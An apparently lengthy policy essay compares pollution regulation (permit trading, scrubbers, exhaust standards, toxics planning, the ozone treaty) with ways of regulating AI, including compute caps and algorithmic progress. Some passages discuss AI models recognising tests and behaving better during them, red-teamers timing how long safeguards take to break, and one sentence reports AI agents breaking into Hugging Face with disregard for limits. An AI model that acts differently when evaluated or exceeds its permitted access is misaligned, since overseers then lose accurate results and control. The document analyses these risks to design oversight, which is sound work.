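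American wetlands trading has a related weakness. A builder who destroys a wetland can pay a company, called a mitigation bank, to restore or protect one somewhere else. Regulators often count acres because they cannot easily measure how well a wetland purifies water or prevents floods. Weisbach points out that the builder, unlike someone buying a bicycle, has no interest in checking that the purchase works. Weisbach would be surprised if the new wetlands fully replaced the old ones over the long run.

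An AI regulator should therefore refuse credits for models that a developer claims it would have trained but did not. If developers used 100 such credits and only 16 were genuine, the cap would in effect rise by 84 units.

Christoph's risk multiplier depends partly on the same kind of judgement as an offset, although it is not one. A developer whose multiplier is too low has no reason to report the error.

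### Weisbach's five conditions

Weisbach uses this history to explain when trading works. He lists five conditions:

- The pollutant is well mixed, so a unit does the same harm whoever emits it.
- The government can measure it.
- The cost of the next cut varies widely between firms.
- The market is deep, with many trades and a price that everyone can see.
- People do not object to the sale on moral grounds, and no market failure, such as buyers who lack information, makes trading harmful.

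Carbon dioxide meets all five conditions. Trading can still work for a pollutant that fails one, but it loses some of its advantage over other kinds of regulation.

The depth condition is a particular problem for AI, because Christoph himself says that a handful of firms do most frontier development. Thin markets have a poor record. Several governments let sewage plants and factories meet their water pollution limits by paying farmers to reduce runoff, which should save a lot of money because farmers can often cut pollution far more cheaply. A 2013 survey found only about three dozen such programmes, active or completed, and many had few trades.

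Car makers are a closer comparison because they are large companies that compete with one another. Under American fuel-economy rules, a company whose cars beat the required average can sell credits to one whose cars miss it. Only manufacturers can take part, and the government does not publish prices. From 2012 to 2015, companies traded about 7% of the credits they held. Trading could reduce the cost of a 40% improvement in fuel economy by 7% to 16%, according to one estimate in Weisbach's article.

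Even a modest market can help a firm that far exceeds the standard. Weisbach notes that credits for zero-emission vehicles, under rules in California and nine other states, became a major source of funding for Tesla. An unusually safe AI developer might benefit similarly if its rivals needed to buy its permits.

But the developer might prefer not to sell. Suppose a rival would pay $200 million for the developer's spare permits and use them to release a model that cost the developer $500 million in profits. The developer would do better to leave the permits unused. A power company can't keep carbon permits from a buyer by refusing to sell, because the buyer can go to thousands of other sellers. But if only five developers hold permits, one refusal could stop a rival's training run. The rule would then protect the largest firms, whether or not they were the safest.

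### Mercury and the problem of hot spots

Coal contains mercury, which can damage the brains of fetuses and young children. In 2005 the EPA issued a rule that let power plants trade mercury emissions. Medical groups sued because they feared hot spots (see the example of the factories High and Low in the first section). Mercury's danger rises quickly with exposure, so a given amount can do more damage concentrated in one place than spread between two.

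The example of the two factories shows how to weigh this harm against the savings. With equal limits, each factory emits 50 units. After trading, High emits 75 and Low emits 25, and they save $2,500 between them. Suppose the damage around each factory, in dollars, is the square of its emissions. Trading raises total damage from $5,000 to $6,250. The neighbours together lose $1,250, which is less than the factories save, so society as a whole still gains. If each unit of mercury did three times as much damage, the neighbours would lose $3,750, and the trade would do more harm than good.

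A federal appeals court struck down the mercury rule in 2008 because the EPA had not made the findings the law required before it removed power plants from a list of sources that needed strict limits on toxic pollution. The ruling was not based on hot spots.

Analysts similarly feared that, under the sulphur programme, old Midwestern plants would buy up permits and acid rain would fall on particular forests and lakes in the East. Instead, the owners of the plants that caused most concern made large cuts, because the plants' age made them the cheapest to clean up or replace.

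Chan and colleagues found a different kind of hot spot, created when permits moved from plants in the West to plants in the East, where more people breathe the pollution. They estimated that this added over $2 billion in health damage in 2002, compared with every plant keeping to its own allocation. That is about ten times their estimate of what trading saved. The programme as a whole was still hugely beneficial because the cap cut so much pollution.

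Congress designed the programme to protect forests and lakes, but most of the benefit came from cleaner air for people. Permits traded one ton for one ton everywhere, regardless of how many people lived downwind. AI evaluators could make the same mistake if they set multipliers for the danger that worries them most today, such as biological weapons, and a different danger turns out to matter more.

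Weisbach describes four responses to hot spots. The government can ignore them if it expects the harm to be small, as Congress did with sulphur. It can divide the market into zones. RECLAIM had two, and coastal plants could not buy permits from inland plants because the wind blows coastal pollution towards the inland cities. The government can also forbid any trade that would push air quality in one place below a set minimum. Or it can make a more harmful polluter buy more than one permit per unit of pollution, which is how Christoph's multiplier works.

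Zones would suit AI badly because there are so few developers. If six developers could trade only with others whose safeguards were about as good, each zone might contain two or three. A minimum standard is more practical. The regulator could bar developers from buying permits unless they had basic protection against theft and misuse. It would have to approve each sale, a requirement that discouraged trading in the EPA's programme of the 1970s. This may be less of a problem for AI, since a handful of developers might make only a few large trades a year.

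Trading ratios would be simpler for AI than for air pollution in one respect. Smoke from different power plants reaches different towns, so an exact system would need a separate ratio for every pair of plants. A stolen or misused model can harm people anywhere, so one multiplier for each developer would be enough, if it were accurate.

Hot spots are not always an argument against trading. Weisbach points out that a uniform rule can also cause them if it treats a dangerous polluter and a harmless one alike. An equal compute limit for every developer would have this fault, though it would at least prevent a careless developer from buying the right to use more.

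### Could firms trade safety itself?

A regulator could leave compute out and let firms trade safety. Weisbach considers this for workplaces and cars, where governments now write detailed rules. Federal workplace rules, for example, require the rungs of most ladders to be between 10 and 14 inches apart. The cost of these rules per life saved ranges from about $100,000 for rules on logging and electrical safety to $78 billion for a limit on formaldehyde.

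Instead, the government could set a maximum level of expected injury for each industry. An employer could space its ladder rungs 15 inches apart if it made another machine safer to compensate. An employer that stayed below the maximum could sell safety credits to one that exceeded it. Officials, who currently inspect only about 1% of workplaces a year, would look at the injuries and deaths that employers already report.

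Counting deaths would not be a useful way to measure safety at most employers. Roughly 3.5 of every 100,000 American workers die on the job each year, so a typical firm with 100 workers would average one death in nearly 300 years. A record of no deaths would be almost no evidence of how safe the firm was. Injuries are common enough to count, at least for larger employers.

Weisbach's main worry is that trading could defeat the purpose of workplace safety rules, which exist partly because workers cannot judge the risks for themselves. If a dangerous firm could buy credits, its workers might not know to ask for higher pay. The risk could also end up with people who have little power to refuse it. The government could publish every purchase of credits and set a minimum level of safety for all firms, but he thinks these measures may not be enough.

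He is more hopeful about cars. The government could set a limit on deaths per mile driven and let manufacturers decide how to meet it. However, manufacturers do not control the weather or how people drive, and in 2020 deaths per mile rose sharply across the country. If every company missed the limit in such a year, nobody would have credits to sell. To prevent such a shortage, the government could let companies save credits or borrow them from future years, or keep a reserve. Cheaper cars might also become less safe, so he would again consider a minimum level of safety.

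AI developers could in principle trade credits for frequent, minor harms, such as wrong medical advice or unauthorised purchases by agents. They would face the same problem as car makers, because a new way around safeguards could spread online and raise every developer's incident rate in the same month. Trading could not cover catastrophes, because they are even rarer for an AI developer than deaths are for a firm with 100 workers.

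Weisbach also asks whether banks could trade their capital requirements. A bank with more capital than it needs would sell credits to one with less, so the requirement would apply to banks on average rather than to each bank. This might be enough, because strong banks can rescue a weak one. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, better-capitalised firms stepped in and made money by doing so. But once a thief has copied a dangerous model, other developers' good safeguards cannot protect the public from it, so for severe risks every developer has to be safe.

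### Compute permits against the five conditions

| Condition | Does compute meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | No | The same amount of compute can do far more harm at a careless developer |
| Measurable | Partly | Inspectors can count operations, but the count is a poor guide to danger |
| Varied marginal costs | Probably | Developers differ in their chips, methods and customers, though nobody has measured by how much |
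| Deep market | No | A handful of developers would trade, and they are rivals |
| No moral or market-failure objection | Partly | Selling computing rights seems acceptable, but selling exemptions from basic safeguards does not |

The record of pollution trading gives good reason to think that a cap could limit total compute, and some reason to think that trading would lower the cost of meeting it. It gives much less reason to expect safer developers. Sulphur and carbon permits worked because every ton that plants stopped emitting did some good, whereas a developer that gives up a unit of compute may have been using it harmlessly.

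A pilot could change this assessment. For two years, a regulator could issue compute permits to the largest developers, meter their use and let them trade permits for modest sums. The cap would be only slightly below the compute they planned to use. Two teams of evaluators would each set a multiplier for every developer without seeing the other team's figures. The regulator would then count incidents, such as successful thefts, unauthorised actions by agents and dangerous answers that got past a filter.

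If the two teams' figures were close, and developers with high multipliers later had more incidents per unit of compute, risk weights could largely solve the hot-spot problem for common harms, and the case for permits would be much stronger. If the teams disagreed, or their figures did not predict incidents, the regulator should drop the multipliers and probably forbid trading too. Regular sales between direct competitors at similar prices would ease the worry about thin markets. If large developers left permits unused while others were bidding for them, a tax or an auction without resale would be better.

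The regulator would learn more from a bad result than from a good one, because developers have little reason to hoard permits or mislead evaluators while the sums are small.

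## What technology standards and toxics prevention achieved

In 1970 the US Congress demanded cuts in car exhaust that no car on the market could achieve, and gave manufacturers about five years to find a way. Lawyers and economists call such rules technology-forcing. The exhaust limits are the main evidence against the claim that standards freeze technology. Economists who prefer permits often make this claim, and Malloy also sees the danger.

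### The limits on car exhaust

The law required 90% cuts in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by 1975, and in nitrogen oxides by 1976. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) describes how hard the manufacturers fought the law. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, claimed the standards could stop car production in the United States.

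The law also let the head of the EPA suspend the limits for a year if manufacturers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings the agency held on this question between 1972 and 1975. The EPA set weaker interim limits for 1975, and in 1977 Congress postponed the full cuts again.

| Pollutant | Original limit for cars (grams per mile) | Original date | Actual limit in that year | Year the original limit took effect |
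|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

Even the interim limits changed how companies built cars. Engineers had known since 1959 that passing exhaust over a catalyst could clean it, but nobody had made a converter fit for ordinary cars. By the mid-1970s nearly every new American car needed one. The converter's metals turn the three pollutants into harmless gases without being used up, and the basic method has changed little since.

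The law set emission limits without requiring catalytic converters. Honda met the original 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons with a redesigned engine and no converter, which made it harder for Detroit's carmakers to argue that the limits were unachievable.

*Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) uses official tests of nearly every new model sold since 1972, along with older data. Average carbon monoxide emissions from new cars and light trucks fell from 83 grams a mile in the 1960s to 0.5 grams in 2020. Emissions of all three pollutants in the study fell by more than 99%.

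They estimated how much of the decline the standards caused by comparing vehicles under California's stricter limits with vehicles under the federal ones, and cars with trucks in years when the limits changed for only one of them. They attribute between half and all of the decline to the standards. Other explanations look weak, since cleaner exhaust does not make a car drive better and few buyers know what their car emits. Emissions of carbon dioxide, which the exhaust standards do not limit, also fell much less.

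The measured effects of carbon pricing, roughly 5% to 21%, look small beside this. But no cheap device removes carbon dioxide from a car's exhaust, so the gap reflects differences between the pollutants as much as between the policies. A tax on car fumes was never a practical alternative, because measuring what each car emits on the road is expensive and inaccurate. Jacobsen and colleagues believe no government has ever tried one.

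Technology-forcing standards can also be too demanding. In 1990 California required 2% of the cars that the largest car makers sold there in 1998 to produce no exhaust. Batteries were still too heavy and expensive, and the state withdrew the 1998 target in 1996. Engineers developing the catalytic converter had to finish a device that already worked in the laboratory, but electric cars needed a much better battery.

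### Scrubbers, and the plants that escaped them

Power station rules are the standard example of a government locking in one technique. In 1977 Congress required most new coal plants to install scrubbers, which spray exhaust gas with a substance, usually limestone mixed with water, that absorbs sulphur dioxide. The scrubbers had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide. Even plants that burned very clean coal had to remove 70%.

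The 1977 scrubber rule made little sense as pollution policy, since switching to cleaner coal was often cheaper. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001) explains that the rule was meant to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal. Plant owners did little more than the rule required. Of the scrubbers installed under it, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulphur dioxide and only 17% removed more.

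Existing plants did not have to meet the federal standards for new ones, because Congress worried about the cost of refitting them. This gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. Suppose an old plant costs $50 million a year to run and emits 100 units, while a new one would cost $45 million a year, including construction, and emit 60. Without a scrubber requirement, the owner would replace the old plant and emissions would fall by 40 units. If the law required a scrubber that added $10 million a year, the new plant would emit only 6 units but cost $55 million a year, so the owner would keep the old plant and emissions would stay at 100.

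Exhaust standards barely affect vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which produce most of the pollution from American passenger vehicles. Stricter limits also make new cars more expensive, so people drive old ones for longer. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that basing annual registration fees on the damage done by each type and age of vehicle would be worth about $300 billion, compared with $20 billion to $30 billion for introducing the 2004 standards a year earlier.

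The sulphur permit market did better here, because its first phase covered the dirtiest existing plants. An AI standard that applied only to new models would repeat the mistake of 1977. A developer could keep selling an old model with weak safeguards for years, and a more expensive standard would give it more reason to do so. The rule should set a date by which models already in service must comply or be withdrawn. A deadline would not work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to set the standard for open-weight models early.

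### Which instrument produced better inventions?

Popp's study compares innovation before and after a 1990 law moved the United States from the scrubber rule to permit trading. Sulphur-control patents made up a larger share of all American patent applications before the law than after it, although economic theory predicts more innovation under trading.

Popp then used records from 180 scrubbers to measure the patents' effects. Patents granted before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur dioxide. Patents granted in the 1990s lowered running costs and also improved removal, with each year's new patents raising the removal rate by about 1.6%. To check whether the older inventions had just been slow to spread, he assumed that a patent had its greatest effect after 17 years, and the older patents still made almost no difference to removal.

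The incentives explain this well. Under the 1977 rule, a plant gained nothing by removing 95% of its sulphur dioxide instead of 90%. Under trading, the same improvement would free 5,000 permits for a plant that produced 100,000 tons before scrubbing. Permits sometimes sold for $100 a ton in the 1990s, which would make those worth $500,000. Of the scrubbers installed under the new law, 73% removed at least 95% of the sulphur dioxide.

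Some of that improvement may reflect a change in which plants bought scrubbers. Once plants could switch to cleaner coal or buy permits instead, those that still chose scrubbers were probably the ones that stood to gain most from very good ones. Popp controls for the price and sulphur content of coal, but this may not fully account for the change in buyers.

*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) is more favourable to the standards. London power stations had cleaned their exhaust gases as early as 1926, but American law created a market for scrubbers. The number of American companies selling them rose from one to 16 in the 1970s. Taylor and colleagues find that regulation, and even the expectation of it, did more to encourage invention than public spending on research. In a companion paper (2004), they add that running costs fell predictably as more plants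 used the technology.

This counts somewhat against Arbel's proposal to pay for safety research first and require the use of its results later. Public money may still help with basic science, but the scrubber companies responded more to the prospect of customers who had to buy scrubbers.

Taylor later studied the American permit markets for sulphur and nitrogen oxides. She found that trading had not stimulated innovation and may have slowed it, according to Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven't stimulated innovation* (2012). Before trading began, analysts had overestimated permit prices, and Driesen argued that low prices weaken the case for expensive inventions.

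The European evidence is slightly more favorable to trading. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, compared companies inside the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. The market increased covered companies' low-carbon patents by as much as 10% without reducing their other patents. Those companies held a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the total rose by only about 1%.

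Strictness seems to matter more than the choice between a standard and a permit, since both produced inventions when doing nothing was expensive for firms. Under the standard, however, once scrubbers reached 90%, later inventions made compliance cheaper but did not make the air cleaner. An AI standard with a single pass mark could likewise lead developers to spend their research money on meeting it more cheaply rather than on further safety improvements. The regulator could raise the mark on a schedule announced in advance, or reward developers for exceeding it, for example with the auction prize that Bornstein and colleagues propose.

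### Planning without bans in Massachusetts

Malloy wants regulators to try preventing pollution before they turn to controls such as scrubbers, which capture a pollutant after a plant has made it. But Malloy admits that there is little evidence of how prevention performs in mainstream regulation, because governments have rarely required it. Massachusetts has one of the longest records of prevention.

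The state's Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 does not ban any chemical on its list, as Illingworth (2025), in *Implementing Toxics Use Reduction*, points out. It applies to companies with at least ten employees that use large amounts of a listed chemical. They must:

- report each year how much they use, waste and release
- pay a fee that depends on the number of chemicals and employees
- write a plan every two years that identifies ways to use less and works out which would save money.

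A state-certified planner must approve the plan, but the company does not have to carry it out. The fees pay for free, confidential advice to companies and for a research institute that tests safer substitutes.

MassDEP's *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026) calls the programme "a resounding success". Between 1990 and 2024, reported use of toxic chemicals fell from 1.2 billion to 561 million pounds, and releases at companies' sites fell from 21 million to 1.8 million pounds. The list of chemicals and the reporting thresholds changed over the years, so the state prefers to track a fixed set of chemicals and industries from 2007.

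| Change from 2007 to 2024 | As reported | Adjusted for higher production |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals used | −53% | −71% |
| Waste generated | −33% | −59% |
| Released on site | −74% | −84% |
| Sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal | +6% | −35% |

Much of the fall in use came from one factory, Styrolution, which used more than a quarter of the 2007 total and stopped operating in Massachusetts in 2014. Reported use dropped by 160 million pounds between 2014 and 2015, or 38% of the total decline since 2007. The adjustment for production does not seem to correct for this closure. In the year that use fell by 26%, the state's production index fell by only 1%, so the adjusted figures make most of the drop look like successful prevention.

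Toxic releases also fell nationally, by 21% over ten years (EPA, 2024). In Massachusetts, on-site releases in the 2007 group fell by 39% between 2012 and 2022. The two figures cover different chemicals and kinds of release, but they suggest that releases fell further in Massachusetts than nationally.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing states. Fourteen adopted planning rules of this kind in the 1990s, and *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tracked about 31,000 factories in states with and without them. Factories under the rules cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to avoid creating pollution, even though the rules allowed a company to write a plan and ignore it.

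The figures still come from the companies themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check them. It also finds that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect on releases, so a study of one state could easily attribute the federal law's effect to local rules.

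Copying the planning duty for AI would cost little. Developers could report what dangerous material they train on and write a yearly plan for using less of it. Massachusetts companies often found that toxic chemicals were costing them money, but AI developers may not save anything by cutting dangerous training data. A planning rule would probably help most where the safer method costs almost nothing extra. Filtering out dangerous biology data may be one such case, since it added very little to the cost of training in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

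### The ozone layer, and what replaced the banned chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went beyond planning and set limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. At first, rich countries agreed to halve their use by the end of the century. Substitutes arrived faster than expected, and by 1992 these countries had agreed to stop production almost completely by 1996. The CFC deadline moved earlier instead of slipping repeatedly like the one for clean cars.

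To reach these limits, the US EPA gave each producer and importer a share of tradable allowances based on its business in 1986. The allowances were weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8 compared with 1 for CFC-11, so a company that gave up 100 tonnes of CFC-11 could make 125 tonnes of CFC-113. This is the same idea as Christoph's risk multiplier, but chemists could calculate the weights from how the molecules behave in the atmosphere.

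Congress also taxed the chemicals from 1990, at rates based on the same weights. Companies traded allowances knowing that a ban was coming and would make the allowances worthless. The world has now phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. Because the tax, the trading and the coming ban overlapped, this success cannot settle the argument between bans and markets.

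Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. The Montreal Protocol also covered the fumigant methyl bromide. One replacement was methyl iodide, which the EPA approved for strawberry fields in 2007.

When a company replaces a banned substance with one that turns out to be about as bad, chemists call it regrettable substitution. This happened with till receipts, which used to contain bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical that interferes with hormones and can pass through the skin of cashiers. The EU restricted BPA in receipt paper from January 2020, and many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a close relative that does the same job. In January 2023 the EU added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern because it also harms reproduction and disrupts hormones.

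The paper makers had obeyed the law, but it covered only one molecule, and the cheapest way to comply was to switch to the most similar one it did not cover. A rule covering all bisphenols with similar effects would have prevented the switch, as would a requirement to test the replacement first.

AI developers could make a similar substitution without intending harm. If a law required them to leave dangerous biology out of training data, a developer might comply and then give the model a search tool so that it could still answer biologists' questions. The tool could supply what the filter had removed, as documents did in *Deep Ignorance*, and leave the model nearly as dangerous as an unfiltered one. The regulator should therefore test the complete product, including its tools, for the dangerous ability it was worried about.

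### Do strict standards pay for themselves?

In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter argued that companies overlook many savings, and that a strict but flexible standard pushes them to look. Under this view, known as the Porter hypothesis, the resulting inventions may cover the cost of compliance and give the company a lead over foreign rivals that face the same rules later. Critics replied that companies would usually find such savings without a regulator's help.

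Supporters can cite Massachusetts, where companies achieved lower costs and better protection for workers and the public, according to TURI (2026), the research institute that the programme's fees support. But success stories collected by the programme cannot show how often the plans failed to save money.

Lee and colleagues tested part of the hypothesis on cars by counting emission-control patents from 1970 to 1998. They conclude that the standards stimulated innovation and made American manufacturers more innovative than their foreign rivals. This did not make the American companies more commercially successful, and they lost a large part of their home market to Japanese companies over the same period, for reasons largely unrelated to emissions.

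The claim that regulation leads to innovation has held up fairly well in broader tests, though not everywhere. Taylor and colleagues cite one study from the 1990s that found no link between pollution-control spending and patents, and another that found that patents followed such spending by about two years.

Little evidence supports the stronger claim that the innovation pays for the regulation. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie and colleagues, 2011) surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven countries and found that stricter policy led to more environmental research, which helped the business but not by enough to cover the cost of the policy. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review of the evidence reached much the same conclusion and found that losses in competitiveness were usually small.

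So a government should expect an AI safety standard to cost developers something, and should justify it by the harm it prevents. Volvo's seat belt was worth having because it prevented injuries, whether or not it made cars cheaper.

### What a technology-forcing rule for AI would need

The exhaust limits worked because engineers knew that fewer grams of pollutant per mile was always better and that a catalyst would reduce emissions. A few AI hazards are similar. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text. A standard could require open-weight models to resist ten times as much within three years. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a large commercial model, but the amount of retraining a model resists can be measured, and filtering increases it.

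Deception is currently a poor candidate for a deadline, because researchers have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive its users and no technique that reliably reduces deception. Setting one now would resemble California's 1990 order for electric cars, and developers would meet the deadline by finding the easiest test.

Cheating was a problem even with exhaust, which is far easier to measure. The official test specifies the fuel and the car's speed at every second for 30 minutes. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test and turn their pollution controls fully on only during it. The scandal cost the company $22 billion in the United States. An AI model might recognise a test and behave better during it without anyone having programmed it to, so a developer could unknowingly give the regulator a false result.

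To deal with ordinary failures, the EPA requires manufacturers to test samples of cars that people have driven for years. The agency audits some of the results, and cars that fail go back for repair. Recalls affected 80 million vehicles between 1975 and 2008, about 16% of those sold. Because recalls are expensive, manufacturers build cars to emit less than the limit. This approach is worth copying for AI. A regulator could test models without notice through ordinary customer accounts, and order a developer to withdraw or repair a model that did worse than in the official test.

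The deadline also has to be believable. In the 1970s, carmakers that missed their deadline faced what was in effect a ban on selling new cars, and they could guess that no government would shut down the industry. A handful of AI developers could assume the same if they all missed a deadline together. A rising charge would be easier to enforce. A developer that owed $5 million for the first month of delay, $10 million for the second and so on would have paid $50 million after four months. If it could comply for $30 million, it would have little reason to delay, and the government would not have to take a popular product off the market. For the most dangerous abilities, a charge would not be enough, and the government would have to be willing to refuse a release.

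A one-year suspension, like the one in the 1970 law, seems sensible if the regulator's staff can judge whether developers are telling the truth. It would also help if one developer could comply while the others said they couldn't, as Honda did. A company that passed early could gain customers while its rivals paid the charge.

### How to tell whether it had worked

A rise in safety papers or patents after a standard took effect would not be enough evidence that the standard had made AI safer, because the scrubber patents show that inventors can work for years without making anything safer. Higher official test scores would not be enough either, because developers could design systems to behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

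Before the law passes, a regulator should record which methods developers use and how well they work. It could pay outside experts to attack the models and record how long they take to get dangerous help. The standard would then cover some hazards first and comparable ones later, much as federal exhaust limits changed at different times for trucks and cars.

Suppose experts needed 20 hours on average to get past the safeguards on biology before the standard, and 100 hours three years later. For cyberattacks, which the standard did not yet cover, the time rose from 20 hours to 50. General progress would then explain a 2.5-fold increase, and the standard a further doubling for biology. This estimate would be convincing only if the experts were equally skilled in both years and the developers had not moved staff from one hazard to the other.

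The techniques developers used to pass would also be evidence of what the standard achieved. If nobody had used them at full scale before the law, and developers adopted them shortly before the deadline, the standard probably forced their adoption. If almost every developer scored exactly the minimum, with the technique on which the regulator had based it, the standard would have spread an existing method. That can still be worth doing, as it was with scrubbers, but the regulator would need to raise the minimum before anyone looked for a better method.

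## Whether compute or capability can stand in for risk

Nobody can measure expected harm, so a tax or permit has to be based on a proxy. The obvious proxies are compute and capability, meaning what a model can do. Subsidies raise a similar problem, because the government can see how much a developer spends on safety but not how much harm that spending prevents.

A charge on compute makes sense only if more compute makes a model more capable and a more capable model is more dangerous. A charge on capability depends only on the second assumption. A payment for safety work makes sense only if safety spending reduces risk.

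### Risk can fall as capability rises

Suppose a model's risk is its capability, meaning the chance that it can do a certain harmful task, multiplied by the chance that its safeguards fail. For three hypothetical models, the table compares a charge of $1 million per percentage point of capability with the same charge per percentage point of risk.

| Model | Can do the task | Safeguards fail | Risk | Charge on capability | Charge on risk |
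|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 10% | $20 million | $10 million |
| B | 50% | 10% | 5% | $50 million | $5 million |
| C | 90% | 30% | 27% | $90 million | $27 million |

Capability rises from A to B to C, but risk falls from A to B and then rises from B to C, so the relation is not monotonic. A developer that replaced A with B would halve the risk, but it would pay $30 million more under a charge on capability and $5 million less under a charge on risk.

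The result depends on the safeguards staying in place. If thieves copied all three models and removed the safeguards, the risks would be 20%, 50% and 90%, the same as their capabilities. Capability is therefore a better unit for open-weight models than for models that stay on a company's servers.

B may also attract more misuse because it is more useful. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat a model's capabilities as a guide to how widely people will use it. If people attempted the harmful task four times as often with B as with A, B would cause twice as much harm in total, despite its better safeguards.

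Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether capability can stand in for risk. Rathi and Radford found that filtering knowledge out of training data worked better in larger models, so at least one safeguard may keep up with capability. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July needed considerable skill, and weaker agents with the same disregard for limits would probably have failed.

### What a fixed cap on compute would allow

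Heim and Koessler's case for compute starts from scaling laws, the regular pattern in which models trained with more compute make fewer errors. Fewer errors usually mean greater capability, and a more capable model may do more damage if people misuse it or it pursues the wrong goals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's objection that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

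The relationship between compute and capability changes partly because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Researchers multiply the compute a developer uses by this gain in efficiency to get its "effective compute". A cap on compute limits the amount used but not the gain in efficiency.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast efficiency improves. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale with the formula

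score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as methods improve. Ho and his co-authors estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

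That figure is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only 12 models. One model family alone implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023, which Ho also worked on, was about 3. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

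*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the highest estimates. It examines how quickly followers can match a capability a leader already has. It estimates factors of 16 to 60 per year from models released between 2023 and 2025, and expects about 20 for the following year. Some of this measured progress may not be real, since developers can tune models for benchmarks without improving them as much elsewhere.

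| Source of estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after two years under a fixed cap | Yearly cut in the cap that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 9 times | 67% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 36 times | 83% |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 100 times | 90% |
| MIRI, for followers | 20 times | 400 times | 95% |

No pollution market has had to tighten its cap this fast. The caps in Los Angeles were due to fall by 70% over about ten years, while a compute cap would have to fall by almost as much every year under the lowest estimate of efficiency gains. Errors in the estimate would also compound quickly. If the regulator lowered the cap each year to cancel a threefold efficiency gain and the real gain was sixfold, effective compute would still double every year.

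A fixed cap on training compute would still slow capability gains. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models have gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and would have gained about 0.3 if training compute had stayed the same. At that slower rate, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, about 1.05 units, would take about three and a half years instead of two.

A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that 88% of past efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from changes that help more as training runs grow. Total efficiency rose 3,360-fold over about a decade, but improvements that work equally well at any size contributed only a factor of 2.6. According to Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor in a small experiment and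 26 times less in one that was 30 times larger. Developers that could not make their training runs larger would miss gains of this kind, and the cap would work better than the table suggests.

Counting on this would be unwise. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated the results to models 100,000 times larger. It also left out better training data, which Epoch AI suspects is the main source of progress. According to Epoch's newsletter, models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. A regulator should therefore measure the gain each year and adjust the cap, because any rate written into the law could be wrong severalfold.

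### Compute that a training cap misses

Developers also use compute in ways that do not count toward a training cap. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff at Google DeepMind. Developers have since found ways to add capability with less compute.

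OpenAI probably made its o1 model by training GPT-4o to reason step by step, which seems to have taken less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Yet o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, partly because it also took longer on each answer. Using the same compute for more pre-training would barely have changed the score.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, saves even more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the smaller model. A developer could therefore pay for one large model and distil many capable ones from it at little extra cost.

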